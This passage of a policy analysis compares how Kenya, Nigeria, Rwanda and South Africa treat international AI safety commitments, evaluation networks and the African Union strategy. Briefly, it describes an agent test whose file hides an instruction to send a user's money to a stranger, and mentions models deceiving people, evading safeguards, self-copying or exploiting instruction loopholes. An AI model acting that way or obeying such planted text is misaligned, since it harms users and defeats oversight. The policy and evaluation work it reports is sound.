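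The signatories' commitments are weaker than their warnings. They resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and to build policies that include safety testing tools and public-sector expertise. But they accept that approaches may differ with "national circumstances", and they place a particularly strong responsibility on developers. A Nigerian or Rwandan ministry could therefore claim to have met these commitments without ever testing a model.

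Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union described the risks more precisely in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could help people outside government make chemical or biological weapons, the hazard that the African Union left out of its own list two months later. They also described how a model might escape oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying itself without permission.

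One passage applies even to countries that use advanced AI without developing it. The ministers recognise their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available" in their jurisdictions. People in Nairobi and Lagos use such models every day, so the passage covers Kenya and Nigeria as well as the United States. Neither Kenya's strategy nor Nigeria's contains such a framework. The passage on outside evaluations concerns models that a country develops itself, so for now it hardly applies to the three African signers.

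The ministers also planned to identify risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model poses a severe risk unless someone adds protections. For instance, governments might set a threshold at a model that lets a chemistry student make a nerve agent. Buza and Taha write that governments committed to developing shared thresholds, which is slightly stronger than the original statement. In it, ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers and have the "ambition" of producing proposals before the Paris summit. The summit was the statement's only deadline for governments, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

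South Africa's absence from both lists is weak evidence about its views, because a government that did not attend would be missing whatever its position. The Bletchley list is headed "the countries represented", and the Seoul statement is from ministers who took part in a meeting.

### Paris and New Delhi

The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris is the only one of the four summit texts that all four governments signed. The African Union Commission also signed, and the statement lists the Continental Strategy among existing international efforts. The statement is much less specific about danger. The signers commend the earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation. Most of the text concerns access to AI, jobs, energy and the gap between rich and poor countries. Britain and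 the United States did not sign.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 moved further in the same direction. One of the seven themes in the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) is "secure and trusted AI". Under it, the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. They do not mention catastrophe, weapons or loss of control. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a shift from safety at the first two summits to development and the spread of AI at the New Delhi summit.

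Kenya and Rwanda are on the official list of 92 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, but Nigeria and South Africa are not. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers on 21 February, so the list grew after the summit, and more names could follow.

The change of subject suits many African priorities. The Kenyan government's concern about falling behind, for example, is much closer to the New Delhi text than to the Bletchley one. But Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) reports that experts doubted whether the meeting or its declaration could change how the world governs AI. Their doubts are well founded, because the declaration's endorsers mostly "take note" of projects they are free to ignore.

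### Kenya and the international network

Kenya also became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes on 21 November 2024, alongside Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It is still the only African member. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that Philip Thigo, the country's special envoy for technology, represented Kenya at the launch.

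The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work: research on the risks of advanced AI, common methods for testing it, shared ways to interpret the results, and help for countries with less expertise. The network's members include "government mandated offices" as well as institutes.

The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The founding statement was about understanding the risks of advanced AI and minimising harm, while the 2025 announcement is about measuring what AI systems can do so that people trust and adopt them. Testing a model for hacking skills fits both descriptions, but the new one would make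 it easier for a member to avoid talking about catastrophe.

At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the network completed its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a paper by the French institute on what to do when money, computing power and staff are short. The French paper's advice, which would suit Kenya well, is to work out which decision a test will inform and then start with light tests.

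Kenya has contributed to the network's joint tests. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the United States found that a model did substantially better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, but the published record shows no African participation. In the second, in February 2025, Singapore tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Kenyan staff checked the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, published as a section of *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The two models' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, and sometimes a model gave part of a harmful instruction despite adding a disclaimer.

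The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked the verdicts.

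Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. It also translated and checked material in Kiswahili and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. The checking mattered because the automated judges' ratings differed from human ratings in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on automated scoring alone could pass a chatbot that was unsafe for Kiswahili speakers.

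There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of these tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the members' roles and concludes that Kenya had gained influence over the tests' content but not over the computers, scoring methods or access to models. It classifies Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", in which African participants supply work to projects that others control.

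That label is a little harsh. Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors, and Canada, a rich country, has not run a model in the published tests either. Adan and colleagues accept that Kenya may have chosen its role, and that the published reports may leave out some of its work. But they are still right that nothing on record shows Kenya could test a new model without another member's help.

The researchers also credit Kenya's safety institute with a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years, but not with its own computing power. Kenya therefore appears to have a working team rather than only a proposal, even if the institute planned in its strategy is not yet fully formed.

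### The International AI Safety Report and the G20

The ministers in Seoul also backed an international scientific report on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition, in January 2025, had an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies. Kenya's member was Nusu Mwamanzi, Nigeria's was Olubunmi Ajala of NCAIR, and Rwanda's was Crystal Rugege of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali. South Africa had no member. Through their members, the other three governments had direct access to the report's evidence on large-scale misuse and loss of control.

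South Africa's main platform was the G20, the group of large economies, which it chaired from December 2024 to November 2025. As chair, South Africa set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development, and promoted an AI for Africa initiative on computing power, skills and data. This agenda was closer to those of the Paris and New Delhi summits than to Bletchley's. It gave South Africa a say in international AI policy without requiring it to take a position on catastrophic risk.

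### New commitments in late 2026

Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on 21 September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries, including South Africa, declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. The office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued the text during the UN General Assembly. The leaders want companies to be more open, and they want models to be tested for safety before release and evaluated by independent experts. They also propose studying an international oversight body that would set common standards and share information about incidents. The article names only some of the signatories, so it is unclear whether Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda joined.

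The declaration goes well beyond South Africa's own framework, where human control means only that people oversee important decisions.

None of the four governments was among the first signers of the Paris Call on 9 November. The six states that signed that day were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, and others may still join. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes a promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

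Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also signed the Paris Call, so it is more relevant to African governments than its short list of states suggests. A Rwandan ministry that joined could ask those companies to keep a promise they made in the same document, but could not compel them to. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power.

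Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His appeal is not binding. All four countries are UN members, so they would not need an invitation to take part, whereas they needed one at Bletchley.

### Why signatures and strategies differ

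One possible explanation is that diplomats and envoys attend summits while ICT ministries write strategies, and the two groups may rarely consult each other. Kenya's case gives this some support, because a special envoy represented the country at the network's launch while the ICT ministry led the work on its strategy.

However, the ministry clearly knew what was happening abroad, since its strategy cites the Bletchley Declaration and came out only four months after Kenya joined the network. Its omission of the hazards of advanced AI therefore looks more like a choice of emphasis than a failure of communication. The separation seems even weaker in Nigeria, because its member of the report's advisory panel came from an agency under the communications ministry.

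The other explanation is that signing a summit text commits a government to little. The wording supports this, since a government could endorse all four texts without having to set a budget, pass a law or report its progress. Kenya and Rwanda signed two statements that discuss the gravest risks of advanced AI and two that do not, which suggests that the host's agenda mattered more than any fixed position they held. A strategy commits a government to more, because a ministry has to find money and staff for what it includes.

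The light demands of these statements cannot fully explain who signed them. The New Delhi text required the least of its signatories, yet Nigeria and South Africa are not among them. Whether a government attended, or how slowly approval moved at home, may matter as much as conviction. Kenya's work in the network also took staff time, which a government interested only in appearances could have avoided. Rwanda's policy, the earliest of the four, predates all these statements.

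Signing required little of the governments, and on balance this explains more than a division between ministries does. But people can still use the promises to hold governments to account. A Kenyan senator redrafting the failed AI bill could point out that ministers meeting in Seoul accepted a role in managing the risks of frontier models available in Kenya. South Africa has the most immediate opportunity, because its leaders backed human control of advanced AI while the department was supposed to be rewriting the national policy. The new policy could require tests of whether operators can shut such systems down.

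## Whether the national texts follow the African Union

The summit promises had little visible influence on the four national texts, and the Continental Strategy seems to have had only slightly more. The texts resemble the Continental Strategy on bias, privacy and jobs, but older international advice explains much of the resemblance. Rwanda's policy predates the Continental Strategy, and the Nigerian draft and the South African framework appeared only weeks after it. The African Union's influence is clearest in Kenya's strategy, where it concerns local development more than safety.

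### Five points of comparison

In the table, "matches" means a national text covers about as much as the Continental Strategy, and "silent" means it does not cover the point. "Not established" means there is too little evidence to judge. The Nigerian column refers to the August 2024 draft.

| Point | Rwandan policy | Nigerian draft | South African framework | Kenyan strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
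| Categories of risk | Not established | Matches | Not established | Matches |
| Advanced AI | Not established | Matches | Goes further on human oversight; otherwise not established | Silent |
| Institutions | Falls short | Matches | Falls short | Falls short |
| Tools | Falls short | Matches | Falls short | Goes further |
| Citation of the Continental Strategy | Impossible, because the policy is older | Not established | Not established | Matches |

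The Kenyan strategy and the Continental Strategy both list job losses, bias, privacy, unequal access, surveillance, false information and energy use as risks. The Continental Strategy also lists electronic waste, while the Kenyan strategy adds data colonialism and the loss of skilled workers. The African Union fears that AI systems will appropriate and misrepresent indigenous knowledge (p. 26), whereas people at Kenya's town halls wanted developers to include more of it (p. 48).

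Nigeria's draft follows the African Union's risk list less closely, though its treatment of risk is about as good overall. It has a category for technical failure, which the African Union's list lacks, and it rates each risk. But its 25 risk factors don't include invasive surveillance, and it has no category for African values.

Whether Nigeria follows the African Union on advanced AI is also a close call. Nigeria's draft names existential risk, an arms race and two alignment problems, while the African Union mentions existential risk once. But the African Union proposes more action. It calls for an ethics board to review large-scale systems and asks states to regulate advanced AI. Nigeria's planned risk management framework could meet that request, but only if it addressed the most capable models.

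Kenya's strategy does not give its planned safety institute the task of studying advanced AI. The institute is still the best argument against the verdict of "silent", since it could do that work.

The African Union wants independent bodies to oversee AI, enforce standards and give people redress (p. 34). Nigeria's proposed regulator would have all of these functions. Kenya's plan includes a safety institute and a complaints mechanism but no independent body with power to enforce standards. Rwanda's government put its AI office inside a ministry, and South Africa's framework leaves institutions to a later policy.

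Kenya's government goes further on tools, since it plans conformity assessments and makes ethical impact assessments mandatory for public bodies, but it falls behind on openness. The African Union recommends public registers that list AI systems, the people they may affect and any incidents. Kenya's nearest equivalent is a public repository of "ethical AI use-cases and best practices" (p. 82). If software wrongly cut off a pensioner's payments, the incident would belong in the registers the African Union recommends but not in Kenya's repository.

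### What the dates allow

| National text | Date | Distance from the Continental Strategy (July 2024) | Could its authors have used the final Continental Strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwandan policy | April 2023 | 15 months before | No |
| Nigerian draft | August 2024 | Weeks after | Only in late revisions |
| South African framework | August 2024 | Weeks after | Only in late revisions |
| Kenyan strategy | March 2025 | 8 months after | Yes |
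| Nigerian strategy | September 2025 | 14 months after | Yes, but most of its dated reading is older |

Rwanda's government could still have drawn on earlier work by the Union, though the existence of that work doesn't show that the government used it. A working group chaired by Egypt first met in February 2021 to work towards a single African strategy. That year, the Union's panel on emerging technologies and its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, also published a report on AI for Africa's development.

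Rwanda's policy may also have influenced the African Union's strategy. The annex to the Continental Strategy describes the policy, including its aim of making Rwanda Africa's AI laboratory and a champion of responsible AI (p. 62). The Union therefore had Rwanda's policy available as an example, and Rwanda was not applying the Union's advice. The African Union also recommends that countries still writing a strategy learn from those that already have one (p. 56).

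The earlier versions of the African Union's strategy matter more than the final text in judging whether the Nigerian draft and the South African framework follow it. Nigerian and South African officials could have read the African Union's May 2024 draft before publishing their own documents, but the Nigerian experts had already written their first version in April.

The reference list in Nigeria's final strategy also suggests that the drafters did most of their reading too early to use the final text of the Continental Strategy. The list's recurring access date is 13 June 2024, the day the African Union announced that ministers had endorsed the Continental Strategy, five weeks before its formal adoption. Entries 30 to 73 in the list from the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy include no African Union documents. The earlier entries could include one, so the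 list is weak evidence that the drafters ignored the Union.

The functions of Nigeria's proposed regulator fit the African Union's recommendation more closely than those of any other body proposed in the four texts, but this resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The Nigerian draft came out within weeks of the recommendation. Independent regulators that check compliance and settle disputes are also common, and Nigeria already has regulators for banking and telecoms, so its drafters did not need to get the idea from the African Union.

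Kenya's government had the most time to use the Continental Strategy, but it had decided to write its own plan before the Union finished. Techpoint Africa notes that Kenya's 2022 Digital Master Plan had already set the goal of a comprehensive AI plan. The Union may have influenced the content of Kenya's strategy, but it did not prompt Kenya to write one.

### How Kenya's government describes the Continental Strategy

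The Government of Kenya mentions the Continental Strategy on pages 34 and 35 and describes it at length on pages 38 and 39. It presents the document as a model that member states can "readily adopt". The description is partly accurate, but some of the provisions it includes are not in the African Union's text.

| Kenya's description | What the African Union wrote |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct for particular industries | Codes of conduct in general, as part of an objective for 2030 (p. 29) |
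| Technical standards | An action area on standards for safety and security (p. 5) |
| Certification bodies to assess AI systems | Nothing |
| Testing and validation before use | Validation of AI for schools (p. 40) and impact assessments before release (pp. 52–53) |
| National AI councils | "Bodies/councils" at national and regional levels (p. 34) |
| A template for countries without AI rules | Model laws that the Union still has to develop (p. 35) |

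The last error matters most because the government's description could lead readers to think that the difficult legal drafting was finished. The African Union lists "flexible and adaptable AI regulation and legislation models" among its future actions. Its Continental Strategy advises creating an oversight body but contains no wording that a Kenyan senator could use in a bill, such as a clause on inspecting AI companies.

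The reference to certification bodies also makes the African Union's safety proposals look stronger than they are. The Union wants national institutions to enforce standards "as they emerge", but it doesn't specify who would certify a product. A hospital in Mombasa that wanted an approved diagnostic tool, for example, would find no certification body set up under the Continental Strategy.

The Kenyan drafters may have confused the Continental Strategy with a paper from AUDA-NEPAD. In early 2024 the agency was working on a white paper, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa*, whose title fits Kenya's account of a "blueprint for AI regulation" better than the Continental Strategy does. AUDA-NEPAD (2024) also prepared a draft roadmap for 2024 to 2033, which it described as a contribution towards a continental strategy. Several African Union papers on the same subject were in circulation,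 so a drafter could easily have attributed a proposal to the wrong one.

Kenya's government did not follow all the advice it reported, either. It describes national AI councils approvingly but does not plan one. It has no equivalent of the Union's public register of incidents or of the Union's rewards for people who find faults in AI systems.

The clearest sign of borrowing from the African Union is the phrase "local first". "Local First" is the first of the Union's guiding principles (p. 28), and a "local first approach" is the last of Kenya's (p. 63). Both passages give priority to local talent and solutions. A distinctive phrase used with the same meaning is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared worry about biased software, which nearly every government has. The phrase concerns who builds AI and for whom, and it does not come with any of the Union's safety proposals.

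The layout of Kenya's plan is closer to that of Egypt's strategy than to the African Union's focus areas. The Kenyan government describes Egypt's strategy as having four pillars and four "enablers" (p. 39), and its own has three pillars and four enablers. The Kenyan drafters had read Egypt's strategy, but planners use these terms widely, so the similarity only suggests that Kenya drew on it.

### Shared sources

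UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence explains more of the similarity than the Continental Strategy does. UNESCO's member states, including all four countries, adopted it unanimously in 2021. Its principles include transparency, non-discrimination, human autonomy, prevention of harm, privacy and accountability. The four governments had therefore accepted most of the vocabulary of responsible AI before the African Union published its strategy.

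UNESCO also worked directly on several of the texts. Besides supporting the Continental Strategy, it assessed Kenya's readiness for AI, and Kenya's government used the results (p. 42). Four of the 151 entries in Nigeria's list of contributors are for UNESCO staff. Kenya's planned "ethical impact assessment" has the same name as UNESCO's method, which the African Union also recommends, so Kenya could have taken the idea from either organisation.

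The African Union and Kenya's government also both cite the OECD's AI principles as standards for trustworthy or ethical AI. These principles are general enough to fit almost any national plan, so they help explain why the texts use similar language, but not why two governments would choose the same institution or test.

European law is a more likely source than the African Union for Kenya's plan to use conformity assessments. Kenya's strategy explains on page 37 that the European Union's AI Act requires these assessments for high-risk systems, and it plans its own on page 78. The African Union's Continental Strategy does not use the term, although Kenya's standards bureau could have contributed it from its ordinary work on products. South Africa's withdrawn draft, with its risk tiers, also resembled European law more than African Union guidance.

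An older African document may also have shaped several texts. The *AI for Africa Blueprint* (2022), from the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa, advises governments to make AI part of a wider long-term strategy and to balance support for the technology with governance. The German development ministry's digital site carried it in August 2022, eight months before Rwanda approved its policy. The Continental Strategy mentions the Blueprint as an earlier initiative (p. 19), and a Smart Africa representative contributed to the Union's text. The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape* lists both as continental frameworks but treats the Union's as the central one. This fits the Union strategy's political standing but does not show that national drafters started from it.

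Some of the similarity comes from a wider trend in technology policy. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* describes AI strategies as part of a "fourth industrial revolution" agenda that earlier produced plans for blockchain, connected devices and drones. Kenya's 2019 task force, for example, covered blockchain and AI together. Governments that write several of these plans in a row tend to reuse headings such as skills, infrastructure, data and ethics, whether or not the African Union asks them to.

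### Funders, consultants and contributors

German development money supported both the Rwandan and Kenyan texts. GIZ supported work on Rwanda's policy through its FAIR Forward programme. The Future Society, a non-profit specialising in AI governance, advised the Rwandan authorities. In Kenya, the European Union and Germany's development ministry paid for the strategy through GIZ. GIZ staff held four of the 24 seats in the working group, one more than Kenya's ICT ministry.

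The African Union was not part of that group. Kenya's ranking of interested parties placed the Union among those to "keep informed", and GIZ, the European Union and other development partners among those that "must be involved" (pp. 50–51). The ranking reflects practical needs, because donors were paying for the work and could fund the next steps. It also shows that Kenya's government did not treat its strategy mainly as a way to carry out the Union's.

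Donors had less control over the content than one might infer from these numbers. The ministry accepts sole responsibility for the text, and many of the concerns in it came from interviews and town halls. The government thanked Britain's foreign ministry among its supporters (pp. 11–12), and Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit. Yet the strategy mentions neither loss of control nor biological weapons, which would probably have appeared if funders had simply passed on their priorities.

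Some funders and experts were involved in both continental and national work. IDRC, a Canadian government research funder, supported AUDA-NEPAD's white paper and roadmap, and Kenya's government also thanks IDRC. The draft roadmap is on the website of Chinasa T. Okolo, a researcher who also appears in Nigeria's list of contributors. Ideas can spread this way without being cited, so the African Union may have influenced a national text that does not list it as a reference.

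Large technology companies were better represented than international organisations among the contributors to Nigeria's strategy. Of the 151 entries in the list of contributors, Huawei has seven, Microsoft and Meta five each, Amazon three and Google two, a total of 22. Nobody is listed as representing the African Union. One contributor came from Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which gave the drafters a direct link to Rwanda's experience.

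The Nigerian draft proposes the most independent regulator in the four texts, even though companies that sell AI, which have an interest in light rules, contributed to it. These companies may have had more effect on details that the draft leaves out, such as fines and the power to stop a system, but the list of contributors doesn't record who argued for what. Many of the other contributors came from universities, whose staff had less to lose from strict rules.

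### What could bring the four countries closer

The Union cannot make its members follow the Continental Strategy, but it could make following it easier, most usefully by finishing the model laws. Kenya is still working on an AI policy, South Africa is rewriting its own, and Nigeria's legislators are considering several bills. A model clause that let a regulator inspect software and order its owner to switch it off would save all three countries work. If the Union waits until its review in 2027, some of them may by then have settled on incompatible rules.

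The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* calls regional harmonisation a priority but accepts that national contexts "may produce different regulatory pathways". It also finds that most countries have little technical capacity to assess risks specific to AI, which strengthens the case for shared testing. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, could keep different regulators and still use the same test of a health chatbot in Swahili and Hausa.

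Unlike the Continental Strategy, the Malabo Convention is legally binding, but only on states that have ratified it. It covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybersecurity. The 15 ratifications it needed to take effect included Rwanda's but not those of Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa.

The four countries have nonetheless moved closer through their own data protection laws. Akana and King'ori expect such laws to be key to regulating AI across Africa. The Convention could help regulators cooperate when, for instance, a lender in one country misuses the data of borrowers in another.

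Kenya and Rwanda could also arrive at common rules through the East African Community, to which both belong. Kenya's government plans to harmonise the region's data, tax and cybersecurity laws so that data can cross borders securely (p. 79). It regards existing regional frameworks on data protection, health and trade as a foundation for common AI rules (p. 35). Common data rules could improve safety. For example, if hospitals in Nairobi and Kigali could pool chest X-rays, testers of diagnostic software would be more likely to find patients whose tuberculosis it missed.

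### What could push them apart

Kenya's government wants to strengthen its requirements for keeping data in the country (p. 72), and Rwanda's law requires permission to store personal data abroad. The African Union, by contrast, encourages member states to share data and warns that data sovereignty rules can make it hard for researchers to use computers in other countries (pp. 45–46). Regulators could reduce this conflict by sending the software to each country, running the same test there and sharing only the results.

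Rivalry is a further obstacle, since Kenya's government wants its country to be Africa's leading AI hub and Rwanda's wants its own to be Africa's AI laboratory. Competition could raise standards if investors preferred a country with a trusted regulator, but it could also weaken them if, for example, a company offered to build a data centre in whichever country scrutinised its models less.

The Kigali declaration of April 2025 could reduce that pressure if it is funded. It includes plans for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund and an Africa AI Council. The declaration is not a treaty, and a new council could duplicate the advisory bodies that the African Union already has or plans. But a fund has more leverage than a readiness index because it can withhold money. If it financed only projects that had passed an agreed safety test, a company would face the same test in Kenya and Rwanda, and neither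 government would gain by dropping it.

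## Whether leaving out catastrophic risk is a gap or a sound priority

Before several African countries could share a safety test, they would have to agree on which dangers to test for. Some people interviewed for Kenya's strategy had a similar concern. They asked for a definition of AI safety suited to the Global South, a loose name for the world's poorer countries, and for principles for safe, ethical and inclusive AI (Government of Kenya, p. 46).

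Kenya could respond to that request by defining safety around everyday harms, such as biased lending, and leaving catastrophic risk to others. Or it could include catastrophic risk but judge it by local conditions, for example by asking how a hospital without reliable electricity would cope with an engineered disease. The interviewees' recorded worries were privacy, misinformation and bias (p. 45), which fits the first response better, but the summary doesn't record anyone arguing that Kenya should ignore larger dangers.

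### The case for the present priorities

Liz Orembo, who serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, argues for paying more attention to present harms. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she separates "model risks", which come from what a system can do, from "deployment risks", which come from how institutions use it. A model could pass every test for deception and weapons knowledge and still be used to run a welfare system that gives people no way to appeal. She considers such harms existential because they slowly destroy livelihoods.

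*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) collects many examples of harm from AI. Altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections and worsened ethnic tensions. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to pose as relatives and ask for mobile money. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared the government would use them against its critics. These cases show that the harms are real, but not how many people they affect across the continent.

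A government can accept all of this without ignoring catastrophic risk. Orembo calls the worries about frontier models legitimate, but she objects to an international agenda that measures little else. Her argument therefore supports a broader definition of safety than the one used at Bletchley.

Scarcity is a more direct reason for governments to leave out catastrophic risk. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, cite the businessman Tony Elumelu, who argued that talk of AI should wait until Africans have basic access to electricity. On this view, AI safety can wait until countries have met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening. That is a good reason not to postpone safety work in general, but a regulator could accept it and still spend its whole budget on current harms such as disinformation,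 with nothing for catastrophic risk.

The argument about lock-in applies better to catastrophic risk. Contracts, technical standards and infrastructure are hard to change later, so a government that ignores advanced AI now may have fewer options when it needs them. For example, a health ministry that signs a ten-year contract without a right to suspend the service could have to keep paying for a model it no longer trusts.

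The cost also depends on what a government tries to do. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of the leading commercial models at $10 or more per million output tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge. At $10, fifty million tokens would cost $500. The paper estimates $6,000 a month for a project of that size, which seems to assume about twelve such runs. Hardware for the largest downloadable models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even second-hand. One per cent of Kenya's estimated AI budget would still provide about eight times the upper figure each year.

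Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the people doing AI safety work in Africa can be counted "on two hands". That estimate is too low if it includes work on present harms, but specialists in dangerous capabilities are certainly rare. A regulator that assigned its only machine learning engineer to test models for weapons knowledge would have nobody left to examine lending software.

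Another argument for the present priorities is that African governments do not control the most capable models. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* mentions a version that might appeal to rich countries, which is that only the few countries that produce most cutting-edge AI need to coordinate. A Nigerian minister could use the same reasoning to leave catastrophic risk to the United States and China.

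Ireri and colleagues partly support that division of labour. They concluded that AI probably could not become misaligned in ways peculiar to Africa, because developers everywhere use the same mathematics and similar model designs. A model that exploits a loophole in its instructions would do so in Lagos as readily as in London. However, unfamiliar languages and conditions could reveal faults that tests elsewhere had missed. An African government therefore has more reason to test finished models than to pay for its own alignment research.

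Some critics also distrust the idea of AI safety itself. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports a "complete absence" of attempts to address anti-Blackness and racial harm in AI safety literature. The paper draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person as the model for all humanity, and concludes that the field does not intend to save everyone from catastrophe. The reported absence can't hold for all work on AI safety, since Segun and colleagues discuss both colonial history and racial bias in facial recognition. The criticism is more plausible for research that focuses on frontier models.

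A milder form of this distrust is common among officials and researchers. Orembo reports that at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. In *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), the University of Cape Town's account of a discussion, Samuel Segun warns against copying the European Union's AI Act without adapting it. He adds that an unenforced law can give an illusion of protection.

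Foreign funding gives the suspicion some basis. British and Canadian public money supported the paper by Segun and colleagues and one contributor to the paper by Ireri and colleagues. Iluobe and Selvan thank people at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which has long given priority to catastrophic risks. But large technology firms can also benefit when strategies leave out these risks, because they profit from rapid adoption. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that such firms influence which issues governments treat as priorities. An official would have to judge each argument on its evidence, regardless of who funded it.

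### The case that something is missing

People in all four countries use foreign models that their governments can do little to inspect. They also depend on safety filters built mainly for English and other widely used languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such filters, and general-purpose models used as filters, work in ten African languages.

The researchers started with questions that 155 professionals in six African countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, had written to provoke harmful answers. For each question they used, a language model wrote five to eight rules suited to the country and subject. Two other models then wrote conversations that either followed or broke the rules. After machine translation and quality checks, the researchers had 2,307 test conversations in African languages, and they asked 15 models to identify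 the violations.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of the models. A model scores high only if it catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

| Model | Conversation and rules in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3 | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger version) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
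| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

PolyGuard was the only one of the 15 to score higher in African languages than in English, and its scores were low in both. Translation errors may explain part of the drop for the others. Even so, a good score in English is poor evidence of how well a filter works in Hausa or Zulu. The conversations also covered subjects such as misinformation, hate speech and expert advice, so the results do not show whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

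Models' general ability is also lower in African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compiled results from seven tasks, including mathematics and reading comprehension. GPT-4.1, which is no longer among the newest models, averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. This gap offers little protection against misuse, because a criminal who gets poor help in Zulu can ask again in English. But a nurse who needs advice in a patient's language has to rely on the weaker answers.

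Weak public services could also make an attack more damaging. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), an account of a webinar, lists poor cybersecurity, data literacy and governance among the reasons that Africans are highly exposed to harm from AI. Ireri and colleagues report that only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and that the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the World Health Organization's threshold of 4.45. If an engineered disease spread at the same speed in Kenya and Britain, Kenyan hospitals would probably run out of staff and beds sooner.

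These figures make greater damage likely, but the researchers did not simulate an attack. Poor internet connections might even limit some kinds of harm, since a hacker cannot lock a clinic's paper records. Ireri and colleagues point out that being offline does not fully protect people, because AI-generated incitement can still reach them by radio and text message.

Ireri and colleagues propose a definition of severe harm close to what the Kenyan interviewees requested. They suggest counting a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs 5 per cent of a country's annual output, which for Kenya would be about $6.5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have set their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would equal about 6 per cent of Britain's annual output but about 150 per cent of Kenya's, so a disaster could ruin Kenya without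 reaching the companies' thresholds.

Iluobe and Selvan make a different argument, about influence. They warn that a few countries are writing the rules for advanced AI with little African input, and that states which stay out will have to live with the results. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) had earlier asked, in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, what role countries of the Global South could play in governing catastrophic AI risk. Preparation may be necessary for influence, but Kenya's limited role in the international network's joint tests suggests that preparation does not guarantee it.

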